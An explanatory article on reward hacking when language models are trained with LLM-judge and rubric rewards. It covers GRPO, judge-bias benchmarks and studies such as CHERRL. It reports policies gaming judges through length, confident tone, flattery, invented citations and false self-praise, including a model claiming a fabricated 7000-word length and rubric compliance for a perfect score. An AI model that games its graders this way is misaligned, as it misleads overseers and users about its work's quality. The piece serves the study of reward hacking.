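# Gaming of LLM Judges and Rubric Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

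## How a judge's opinion becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a mechanical check can supply the score, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or whether the code passes its tests. Much of what people want from language models can't be checked this way, so developers often have a second language model, called the judge, score the answers.

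A judge's score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the quality that developers want. The method works because score and quality largely overlap. But a response can also score higher for features that don't help the reader, and training tends to find such features. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls.

Companies already train large production models this way to some extent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose technical reports describe explicit grading criteria in training or data pipelines, though the companies only partly document the practice.

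### Why some tasks have no pass/fail test

Two good essays on the same subject may share no sentences or arguments, and competent readers may disagree about which is better. *Writing-RL* (2025), a paper on training models for long-form writing, states that rule-based rewards don't carry over from mathematics because writing is subjective and has no correct answer.

Medical advice often contains a checkable fact, but the fact is only part of the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training question about a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The model must say how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the imbalance too quickly can do harm. A program that compared numbers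 would reject an answer of 780, but it would accept an answer of 150 even if the answer gave no reason or added terrible advice.

Research reports add a further problem, because the request usually doesn't specify what a good report would contain. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) observe this in *DR Tulu*, for which they trained a model to search the web and write such reports. Checking a report's claims may also require recent outside sources that no model has in memory.

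### Holistic scores and rubrics

The simplest substitute for a test is a holistic score, a single verdict on the whole answer. In the pointwise form, the judge reads one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. These numbers are easy to produce, but it is hard to know what they mean. *UniCreative* (2026), another paper on training models to write, argues that an "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference for comparison.

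In the pairwise form, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. This removes the need for an absolute scale but takes more judge calls. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the number of calls as on the order of *n* for scoring *n* answers singly and *n*² for comparing them with one another. For 16 answers, that is 16 calls to score each one and 120 to compare every pair. *Writing-RL* avoids this growth by comparing every answer with the same high-quality reference text. Pairwise judging also introduces a bias, since judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first.

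The other substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, which the judge checks one by one. The idea comes from educational measurement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish between rubrics that grade several dimensions on a scale and "atomic" rubrics, in which every item is a yes-or-no question. The rubric for the bicarbonate question is mostly atomic. It awards 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why only a partial correction is safe at first, and fewer points for items on the arithmetic and the patient's data. It subtracts a point if the answer leaves out the risk of overcorrection.

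Training methods differ in how they reward partly met criteria. Shao and colleagues let their judge score each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which also describes training a model to write research reports, reports that the middle grade was an unstable signal, and its method gives a reward only when an answer fully meets the criterion.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to combine the verdicts into one number. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*<sub>k</sub>, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verdict *g*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not.

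$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward runs from 0 to 1, and avoiding a fault earns as many points as the fault's weight, ignoring the minus sign. In a made-up example, a question about a painkiller has three criteria: the answer states the correct dose (weight 5), explains which symptoms call for a doctor (weight 3), and recommends a dangerous drug combination (weight −4). The absolute values of the weights add up to 12. An answer that gives the dose, omits the symptoms and avoids the combination earns 5 + 0 + 4 = 9 points, for a reward of 9/12 = 0.75. If that answer includes the line "consult a doctor if you are concerned" and the judge wrongly accepts it as an explanation of the symptoms, the same answer gets a reward of 12/12 = 1.0.

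Shao and colleagues instead subtract points for faults and divide by the total of the positive weights alone, so the same answer gets 5/8, or 0.625, and the false credit again raises it to 1.0. The most common training algorithm cancels the difference between the two formulas, because for any one prompt each score is the other rescaled and shifted by constants. This holds even though an empty answer scores 4/12 under the first formula, for having avoided the dangerous combination, and 0 under the second.

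### How training reinforces a false credit

That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, known as rollouts. The judge scores every one of them. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of its group by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

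$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of answer *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, *A*<sub>i</sub>, is the advantage of answer *i*. Training makes every word of that answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here are four rollouts for the painkiller question, scored first with correct verdicts and then with one false credit given to rollout B.

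| Rollout | True content | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with the false credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dose; no symptoms; no dangerous combination | 0.75 | +0.90 | 0.75 | +0.29 |
| B | Same as A, plus a vague line about doctors | 0.75 | +0.90 | 1.00 | +1.45 |
| C | No dose; symptoms; no dangerous combination | 0.58 | −0.30 | 0.58 | −0.48 |
| D | Dose; no symptoms; dangerous combination | 0.42 | −1.51 | 0.42 | −1.26 |

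A and B are equally good by the rubric, so correct verdicts would reinforce them equally. The false credit raises B's advantage to 1.45 and cuts A's to 0.29, so training reinforces B, including its vague line about doctors, more than any other answer in the group. C's advantage also falls, although C is the only answer that really explains the symptoms, and the dangerous answer is penalized slightly less.

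A judge's error does more harm when the answers are otherwise equal. If all four deserve 0.75, correct scoring gives each an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge gives one answer false credit, that answer gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so the whole update comes from the judge's mistake. The size of the mistake hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A false credit of 0.01 would produce the same +1.73. In a group of 16, the credited answer's advantage would be +3.87.

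A single update changes a large model very little, and random mistakes would mostly cancel out. Recurring mistakes do the damage, and cheap judges make many of them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one medical criterion in ten. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that large training sets repeat many generic criteria, such as "well-organized", across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion each time it appears, whatever the bullets contain.

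Many training set-ups also include a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. However, many implementations of GRPO set the penalty's weight to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

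### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

Researchers used rubrics to evaluate models before they used them for training. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that GPT-4.1 is the judge. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, so a harmful answer can score below zero. The benchmark averages these scores and clips only the average to the range from 0 to 1.

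Gunjal and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, used this kind of rubric as the reward. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each from a reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. Each criterion has one of four labels, which the researchers converted by hand into weights: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall (0.9). They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so all the weights were positive. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

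The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. Explicit aggregation checks each criterion separately and computes the weighted share that the answer satisfies. Implicit aggregation gives the judge the whole rubric, including its labels, and asks for a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall, which somewhat undercuts the idea of a rubric as a transparent checklist, because it produces a holistic score that nobody can trace back to particular criteria. A generic list of criteria used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

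The main baseline was simple Likert scoring, in which the judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues reported a gain of up to 28% over this baseline on HealthBench-1k, a held-out set of 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The figure in the current version of the paper is up to 31% on HealthBench. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 25 points would count as 25%.

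In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on HealthBench's own prompts. Simple Likert scoring led to a score of 23.9% on the held-out set. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. Rubrics written from a reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by human experts. So much of the gain seems to come from telling the judge anything specific about what a good answer contains.

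The headline gain on HealthBench may be inflated because gpt-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on the benchmark. A policy that had only learned what gpt-4o-mini scores highly would improve on both. The paper's other main result is less vulnerable to this problem. Rubric training also brought a relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions graded against an answer key. But that result is little evidence of how much of the medical gain is real, and neither benchmark shows whether rubrics resist gaming better than holistic scores.

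### Testing for gaming with a second judge

The HealthBench figure lacks a measure of quality independent of the training judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) devised the standard way to get one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, an older kind of judge that learns from human preferences to output a score. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold reward changed.

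It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. This pattern is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning the gold reward followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1, and everything after that point is wasted or harmful training. Larger proxy models gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not: in these experiments it acted like stopping early, holding the policy at an earlier point on much the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

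Studies of language-model judges use the same design. The training judge supplies the reward, and a reference judge, which is a stronger model or a panel that plays no part in training, grades the same answers at intervals. Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on medical rubrics, with gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to the 1,000 prompts in HealthBench-Hard. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. The reference score then declined while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points.

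A gap between a judge's score and true quality is weak evidence of reward hacking on its own, because some judges are simply generous. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. If the bias is a constant 20 points, the judge's curve is the true curve moved up by 20 points, and the two rise and fall together. The gap can change systematically only if the bias changes as the policy changes. The paper therefore defines reward hacking as a state in which the expected bias grows while expected true quality stays flat or drops.

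Gao and colleagues note that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would select partly for noise and the gap would widen, but the gold reward would never fall. A widening gap with both curves still rising is therefore weaker evidence of gaming than a reference curve that falls while the proxy rises.

The test depends heavily on the reference judge. A fixed bias in that judge cannot create the divergence, but errors that change with the policy's style could, and Yang and colleagues concede that the curves alone don't rule this out. They also examined which criteria the training judge over-credited and how the policy's writing changed, and both analyses suggested template-like shortcuts. Mahmoud and colleagues guard against the quirks of any single model by using a panel of three judges from different companies, whose agreement with human graders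 falls within the range of agreement among humans. Neither group trains against its reference judge. One obvious reason is cost, since Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token as gpt-4o-mini and training needs a verdict on every rollout. The training and reference judges also use the same rubric, so if it omits something important, both curves can rise together while the answers get worse.

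## Length, confidence, flattery and self-praise as ways to score

When the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's score falls, the policy has usually learned to produce something that only the training judge rewards. This is often a surface feature, a property such as length or tone that can change without changing the substance of an answer.

Researchers can test a judge by adding length, confidence, flattery or self-praise to an answer, keeping the substance roughly constant, and seeing whether the verdict changes. They can also measure whether the policy's answers contain more of these features as training goes on. Neither test alone shows that the policy is gaming the judge, because training may never lead a policy to exploit a bias the judge has, and answers may get longer because they contain more substance.

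### Why judges credit surface features

In ordinary text, these features correlate with quality. A thorough answer to a question with several parts takes more words than a careless one. People who know a subject tend to state its basic facts without hedging, and they can cite sources and give exact figures. Self-description is usually honest too, so a writer who says they labelled each section probably did. A model trained on such text has some reason to treat these features as evidence of quality, especially when the content is hard to check.

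In human writing, length is evidence of thoroughness because both come from knowledge and effort. Once training rewards the judge's score, a policy can learn to produce length without thoroughness, and length is then very weak evidence.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from error in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026). A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it failed to check the arithmetic has made an error. A judge is biased if its verdict shifts systematically with something irrelevant, such as the word "undoubtedly", when the quality of the answers hasn't changed. A policy could exploit either, but a bias is more useful because the same trick works on every prompt.

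### How strongly judges favour each feature

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to measure these biases. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. For features such as length and tone, a Gemini model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer showed the feature and the better answer had less of it. A stronger Gemini model then removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, leaving about 300 to 400 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of initially correct judgments that became wrong after the rewriting.

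| Feature added to the worse answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 66.0 |
| Confident tone | 5.9 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 35.3 |
| Agreement with the user, or flattery | 8.1 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 26.9 | 39.7 |
| Appeals to authority | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 28.2 |
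| Specific-sounding detail | 1.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 45.5 |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 22.4 | 41.1 |

Length misleads every judge here the most, except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which formatting misleads twice as often as length does. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But developers often use small, cheap models as training judges, so the Qwen3-8B column may be closer to actual training conditions than the Claude column.

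For the best judges, these percentages probably overstate how much the features affect judgments. A judge that is inconsistent on close pairs will reverse some correct judgments no matter what the rewriting added. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, some of which concern the order of the answers or the text around them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 judgments from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points. The same calculation gives a net loss of 4.5 points for o4-mini and 21.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

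In another respect, the benchmark understates the effect of judges' biases. It counts a feature only when that feature outweighs a real difference in quality, but the answers that GRPO compares are often about equally good, so even a slight preference for length can decide which one training reinforces. An older study, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), offers some support for this. Biases affected its judges more on general preference data than on mathematics and science questions, and the researchers suggest this was because the answers in the preference data differed less in quality. However, they tested different biases on the two kinds of data, so the comparison is rough.

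### Length

Ye and colleagues also lengthened answers to mathematics and science questions without adding anything of value. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 2.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the researchers asked it the same question twice. For Qwen2-72B the figures were 11.6% and 0.6%. Some judges favoured answers more as they grew longer, while others began to disfavour the longest ones. A policy trained on a judge of the second kind would gain no reward by continuing to add words.

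In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B-Base on mainly Chinese writing tasks in two separate runs. One run used a scalar (single-number) reward model, and the other used a pairwise judge that writes out its principles and a critique before it scores two answers. The policy from the scalar run wrote answers 45% longer on average than the policy from the judge run (1,872 against 1,292). The two runs also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

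Jia and colleagues noticed that the scalar run's answers, besides growing longer, began to turn into largely unreadable gibberish early in training. Even so, the scalar policy scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, while the policy from the pairwise run scored 8.29. A separate reward model, which agreed closely with human ratings on the company's own test prompts, gave the scalar policy 2.83 and the pairwise policy 3.84.

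Longer answers aren't proof of gaming. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained small models on rubrics for scientific questions. Two of their policies scored higher than GPT-5 and gave longer answers. In the answers they inspected, the extra text included intermediate derivations, stated assumptions and unit checks, which would help a reader verify the result.

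A better test is whether cutting an answer would make it worse. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on reducing gaming in rubric training, includes a grading scale for this, called necessity. An answer earns the top mark of 7 only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. Repetition, pleasantries, and caveats included only to sound thorough all lower the mark. Some developers limit length directly. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the company set a token budget for each type of task, then truncated and penalised answers that exceeded it.

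### Confident tone

Confident tone has a moderate effect on the larger judges in the table. Some small models fine-tuned for judging are far more susceptible. Prometheus-7B reversed 68.4% of its correct judgments when the worse answer sounded more confident.

It is less clear whether policies learn to exploit this. The most direct sign comes from Moonshot and concerns the rubric more than the judge. To train Kimi K2 on open-ended tasks, Moonshot had the model compare its own answers in pairs against a set of rubrics. Under the core rubrics, answers should be concise and, when the user wants a choice, give a single clear recommendation. Two further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not contain any sentence or clause explaining why it is good or how it fulfilled the request.

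The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* concedes that this framework may favour answers that sound confident, even on ambiguous or subjective questions, for two reasons. The preference for a single clear answer may discourage caution or the presentation of several views, and the rules against gaming also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". As printed, neither rule mentions hedging, so the ban on justifying an answer seems to have been extended to any comment on it, including admissions of doubt. This is a plausible way for training to make a model overconfident, but the report does not measure how much K2's tone changed.

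A policy that becomes more accurate should also hedge less, so a drop in hedging would be weak evidence that the policy has learned to sound confident for a higher score. A better test would compare how often the policy is confidently wrong before and after training.

### Flattery of the user

The benchmark's flattery category covers both complimenting the user and agreeing with the user's mistake, so its results don't show how much a compliment alone affects the score. In an example of the second behaviour, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9 and the answer begins "You are absolutely correct." A judge that rewards this agreement is rewarding a false statement, which is much worse than tolerating "Great question!"

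Compliments to the user probably raise scores less than length does, because they help only if the judge sees them as good manners. They can't satisfy a criterion such as "states the correct dose", although they might raise a holistic score or help meet a criterion about warmth. Emotional language can also lower scores, as it generally did with the judges that Ye and colleagues tested, though cheerful wording lowered them the least.

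Moonshot's rule against opening praise suggests that its developers had seen models do this, and another of K2's rubrics penalizes unwarranted flattery anywhere in the answer. But the habit may not come from reinforcement learning, since a policy could pick it up from earlier training data and keep it without ever being rewarded for it. The prompts in *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics during training, list sycophancy with keyword stuffing and length gaming as possible signs of reward hacking. The list shows what the designers were watching for, but it is little evidence of how often policies do it. For flattery, as for confidence, the evidence that training on a language-model judge makes the problem worse is still mostly circumstantial.

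### Praise of one's own answer

The evidence on self-praise is much better. Wang and colleagues observed it in a small Qwen2.5 policy. They first trained the policy to imitate answers by a larger model that was given the rubric, then used reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy's answers increasingly included claims to have met the criteria instead of content that met them.

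One prompt asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution for particles that must keep a minimum distance apart. The policy wrote that it had derived the distribution, that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". It received a perfect score. The claim about length was almost certainly false, because the judge could process only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. A policy with different initial training wrote out actual formulas for the same prompt and scored 0.648.

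To find out how common this was, the researchers searched 4,096 answers from step 600 of reinforcement learning for phrases that mentioned the rubric or vouched for the answer, and flagged 75.2% of them. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The average score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost about 0.57 on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the regrading, and a mechanical check of the quotations removed only another 0.02.

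This comparison comes close to answering both questions about a surface feature. The answers and the judge stayed the same while the grading instructions changed, so the policy had been collecting points that its content didn't earn. Some of the drop in score may come from stricter grading, since a judge that must quote evidence for each point will probably pass fewer criteria even in honest answers.

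The habit also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks, so the policy could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy picked up the habit before reinforcement learning began. They had told the larger model that wrote the example answers to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Some claims of compliance may have slipped in anyway, and reinforcement learning would then have amplified them. In another run they left out the instruction to maximise the score, and the policy took a different shortcut by writing outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, 42.6% of answers had at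 least five bullet points of this sort, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Their remedy was to change the first stage. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answers and learns at each step from the probabilities that the larger model, which can see the rubric, would have assigned to the next word, so it never copies a complete answer written to please a judge. After reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged 1.7% of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889. That small drop is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers regraded only the flagged answers. When GPT-4o-mini graded all answers to a set of held-out prompts under similar anti-gaming instructions, the distilled policy still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, with 0.735 to 0.682 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 to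 0.815 for the 7-billion one.

Self-praise also explains about 60% of the difference in length between the two policies in *Writing-Zero*. Under the scalar reward model, explanations of how well the text met the request took up 417 of the average length of 1,872 (22%). Under the pairwise judge, they took up 58 of 1,292 (4.5%). They averaged 125 in a model with only supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that self-praise occurs without reinforcement learning and that the choice of reward can increase or reduce it.

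The pairwise judge led to less self-praise than the scalar model but was less accurate. On a test set of cultural and creative writing, it picked the preferred answer 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. This kind of test uses a fixed collection of answers, few of which exploit the judge's weaknesses, so developers can't use it to predict how a judge will perform when a policy is learning what that judge rewards.

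Self-praise appeared in *AdvancedIF* (He and colleagues, 2025), which used rubrics to train models to follow complicated instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues recount that the policies produced odd artifacts and wordy self-evaluations that fooled the judge. In response, He and colleagues added criteria against such behaviour to the rubric. Moonshot's ban on self-justification is similar, and for instruction-following tasks the company added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have done what the user asked. General rules like these are practical because they apply to every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of rubrics as rewards for open-ended tasks, and patching each one by hand would be impractical.

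A general ban has a drawback, as K2's trouble with hedging shows. It treats true and false statements about the answer alike. Withholding credit is milder, because self-praise then doesn't affect the score and the judge still credits any real content around it. But the judge has to do more work, finding evidence for each criterion instead of returning a list of yes-or-no verdicts. The policy also has no reason to stop praising itself, except that it could use those words for something that scores.

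### Appeals to authority and false detail

Invented citations have misled some judges. When Ye and colleagues added fake references to answers, ChatGPT changed its verdict in 33.8% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the answers were left unaltered. GPT-4o did so in 21.3% of cases, compared with 7.5%. The rates for GPT-4 Turbo were 15.4% and 14.4%, so the fake references had almost no effect beyond its ordinary inconsistency. Made-up books and quotations were more effective than made-up web addresses. The judges sometimes gave the citations as a reason for their choice.

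In JudgeBiasBench, appeals to authority and specific-sounding detail had little effect on the stronger judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed fewer than 4% of its correct judgments in response to either one. Several fine-tuned judges did very poorly. Auto-J-13B reversed 75.1% of its correct judgments when the worse answer contained more specific detail, and Prometheus-7B reversed 62.5% when it contained appeals to authority.

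The false claim about 7,000 words is a small example of a policy earning credit for invented detail during training, though it was part of a wider habit of self-praise. To address this risk, Moonshot trained a separate judge to find factual claims that nothing in the context supports, and used its output as a reward. This helps when the context contains the evidence, as when a model summarises documents or reports search results, but not when the model cites a book that the judge has never seen.

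Low bias rates are only partly reassuring, because they show that a citation rarely makes a judge prefer an answer that is worse in other ways. A policy in training can add an invented source to an answer that is otherwise as good as the ones it is compared with, and a judge that can't look up the source may have little reason to mark the answer down.

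## How a policy discovers a bias and amplifies it

A judge can have dozens of biases, but a policy trained on its scores usually exploits only a few. Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary training runs which biases the policy exploits, or when, because several act at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality. Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University avoid this problem by giving the judge a bias they chose. This lets them switch on and measure the bias term in their model of a judge's score. They call the set-up CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

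### A judge with a known bias

In CHERRL one model grades each answer twice. It first scores the answer against the rubric in the usual way, which gives a clean score between 0 and 1. Then, under different instructions, it checks whether the answer has one particular feature:

$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean score} + \alpha \cdot \text{bonus}$$

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers record the two parts separately.

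A bonus of 0.5 is so large that an answer earning half the rubric's points scores 1.0 if it has the feature, the same as a perfect answer without it. Few natural biases are that large or consistent, so CHERRL shows how gaming develops when a judge has a strong, consistent bias, but not how often gaming occurs in ordinary training.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and Qwen3.5-27B did both kinds of grading. The prompts came from HealthBench or from VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. The researchers tried four biases:

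- Lexical: particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free to ask" on HealthBench.
- Tone: blessings and polite or reassuring closings.
- Self-praise: statements that the answer is good or meets the request.
- Format: a rigid three-part structure.

Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs, which paired each of four biases with each of two datasets. In the other two runs, the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, the proxy reward and the clean score stayed close together throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are too rare in answers to those datasets' prompts for the policy to have picked them up before training ended.

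The clean score is an imperfect measure of true quality because it comes from a language model with its own biases. To check it, two of the researchers used the same rubrics to grade answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average. The clean score is therefore accurate enough to reveal a large divergence, but probably not a subtle one.

### When gaming starts

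Wang and colleagues date the onset of gaming to the first step that meets two conditions. The average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score must reach a threshold, and a text search must find the feature in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers. The gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earn it. The researchers smooth both measures over five steps and try every pairing of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four minimum shares (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the twelve pairs gives a first step, and the onset is the step that the most pairs agree on.

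| Bias | Dataset | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Lexical | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Lexical | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Neither condition requires the clean score to fall, so the onset marks when the feature has become common, and quality may start to drop earlier or later. The feature first appears before the onset. When the researchers read a sample of high-scoring answers from shortly before the onset of self-praise on VerInstruct, they found at least a trace of self-praise in every one.

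### Why some biases surface early

The wide spread of onsets needs explaining, since the bonus was the same size in every run. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a policy finds a bias sooner if the feature already tends to accompany good answers. They measure this with the odds ratio in the last column of the table, calculated from the first 60 steps of training:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1-P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1-P(B \mid \text{not } T))}$$

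Here *B* means that the answer has the feature, and *T* means that it is a good answer, with a clean score above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in good and poor answers. These made-up counts for 100 good and 100 poor answers show how it works:

| Feature | Good answers with it | Poor answers with it | Odds, good | Odds, poor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | 40 | 40 | 40/60 = 0.67 | 40/60 = 0.67 | 1.0 |
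| Self-praise | 12 | 20 | 12/88 = 0.14 | 20/80 = 0.25 | 0.55 |

In this example, answers that praise themselves tend to be worse. Their low clean scores cancel part of the bonus, so GRPO reinforces them less than it reinforces answers with a friendly closing.

The results fit this account fairly well. Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio always went with a later onset, and the rank correlation between the two across all six runs is −0.83. But six runs are very few, and the two lowest ratios and the two latest onsets all came from self-praise.

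A follow-up with different bonus sizes weakens the case further. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with α raised to 0.3 and then 1.0. The larger bonuses brought the onset forward from step 133 in the original run to 91 and then 70 for the lexical bias on HealthBench, and from 316 to 301 and then 262 for the format bias on VerInstruct. Format had the higher odds ratio at both new sizes (0.88 against 0.79 at α = 0.3, and 0.95 against 0.87 at α = 1.0), so it should have appeared first, but it appeared more than 180 steps later each time. This comparison spans two datasets, but so does the correlation across six runs.

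The odds ratio also leaves out how common the feature is. A feature found in 1% of good answers and 1% of poor ones has a ratio of 1, and so does a feature found in half of each. There is a theoretical reason to expect these two to behave very differently. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on a fixed reward changes the frequency of any yes-or-no feature. For weak optimisation, their result comes to

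$$\Delta p \approx \beta\, p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0),$$

where *p* is the share of answers that have the feature before training, β is the strength of the optimisation, and the last bracket is the average reward with the feature minus the average reward without it. The feature spreads if that difference is positive. But *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a feature in half of all answers and about 0.01 for one in 1% of them, so the same difference in reward moves the rare feature about 25 times less.

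The analysis assumes idealised training with a KL penalty, which GRPO only loosely resembles, but it suggests why gaming can look sudden. If the reward depends only on the feature, each equal increase in β multiplies the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by the same factor. Three doublings of the odds take a feature from 1% to about 7%, a rise that is easy to overlook, and four more take it to 56%.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the role of frequency directly, using flaws that real judges already had. The judges compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, and some accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 such patterns and how often the starting policy produced them. A pattern's exposure is the number of rewards the policy can expect from it per training step,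 calculated by multiplying the two rates by the 256 answers in a step.

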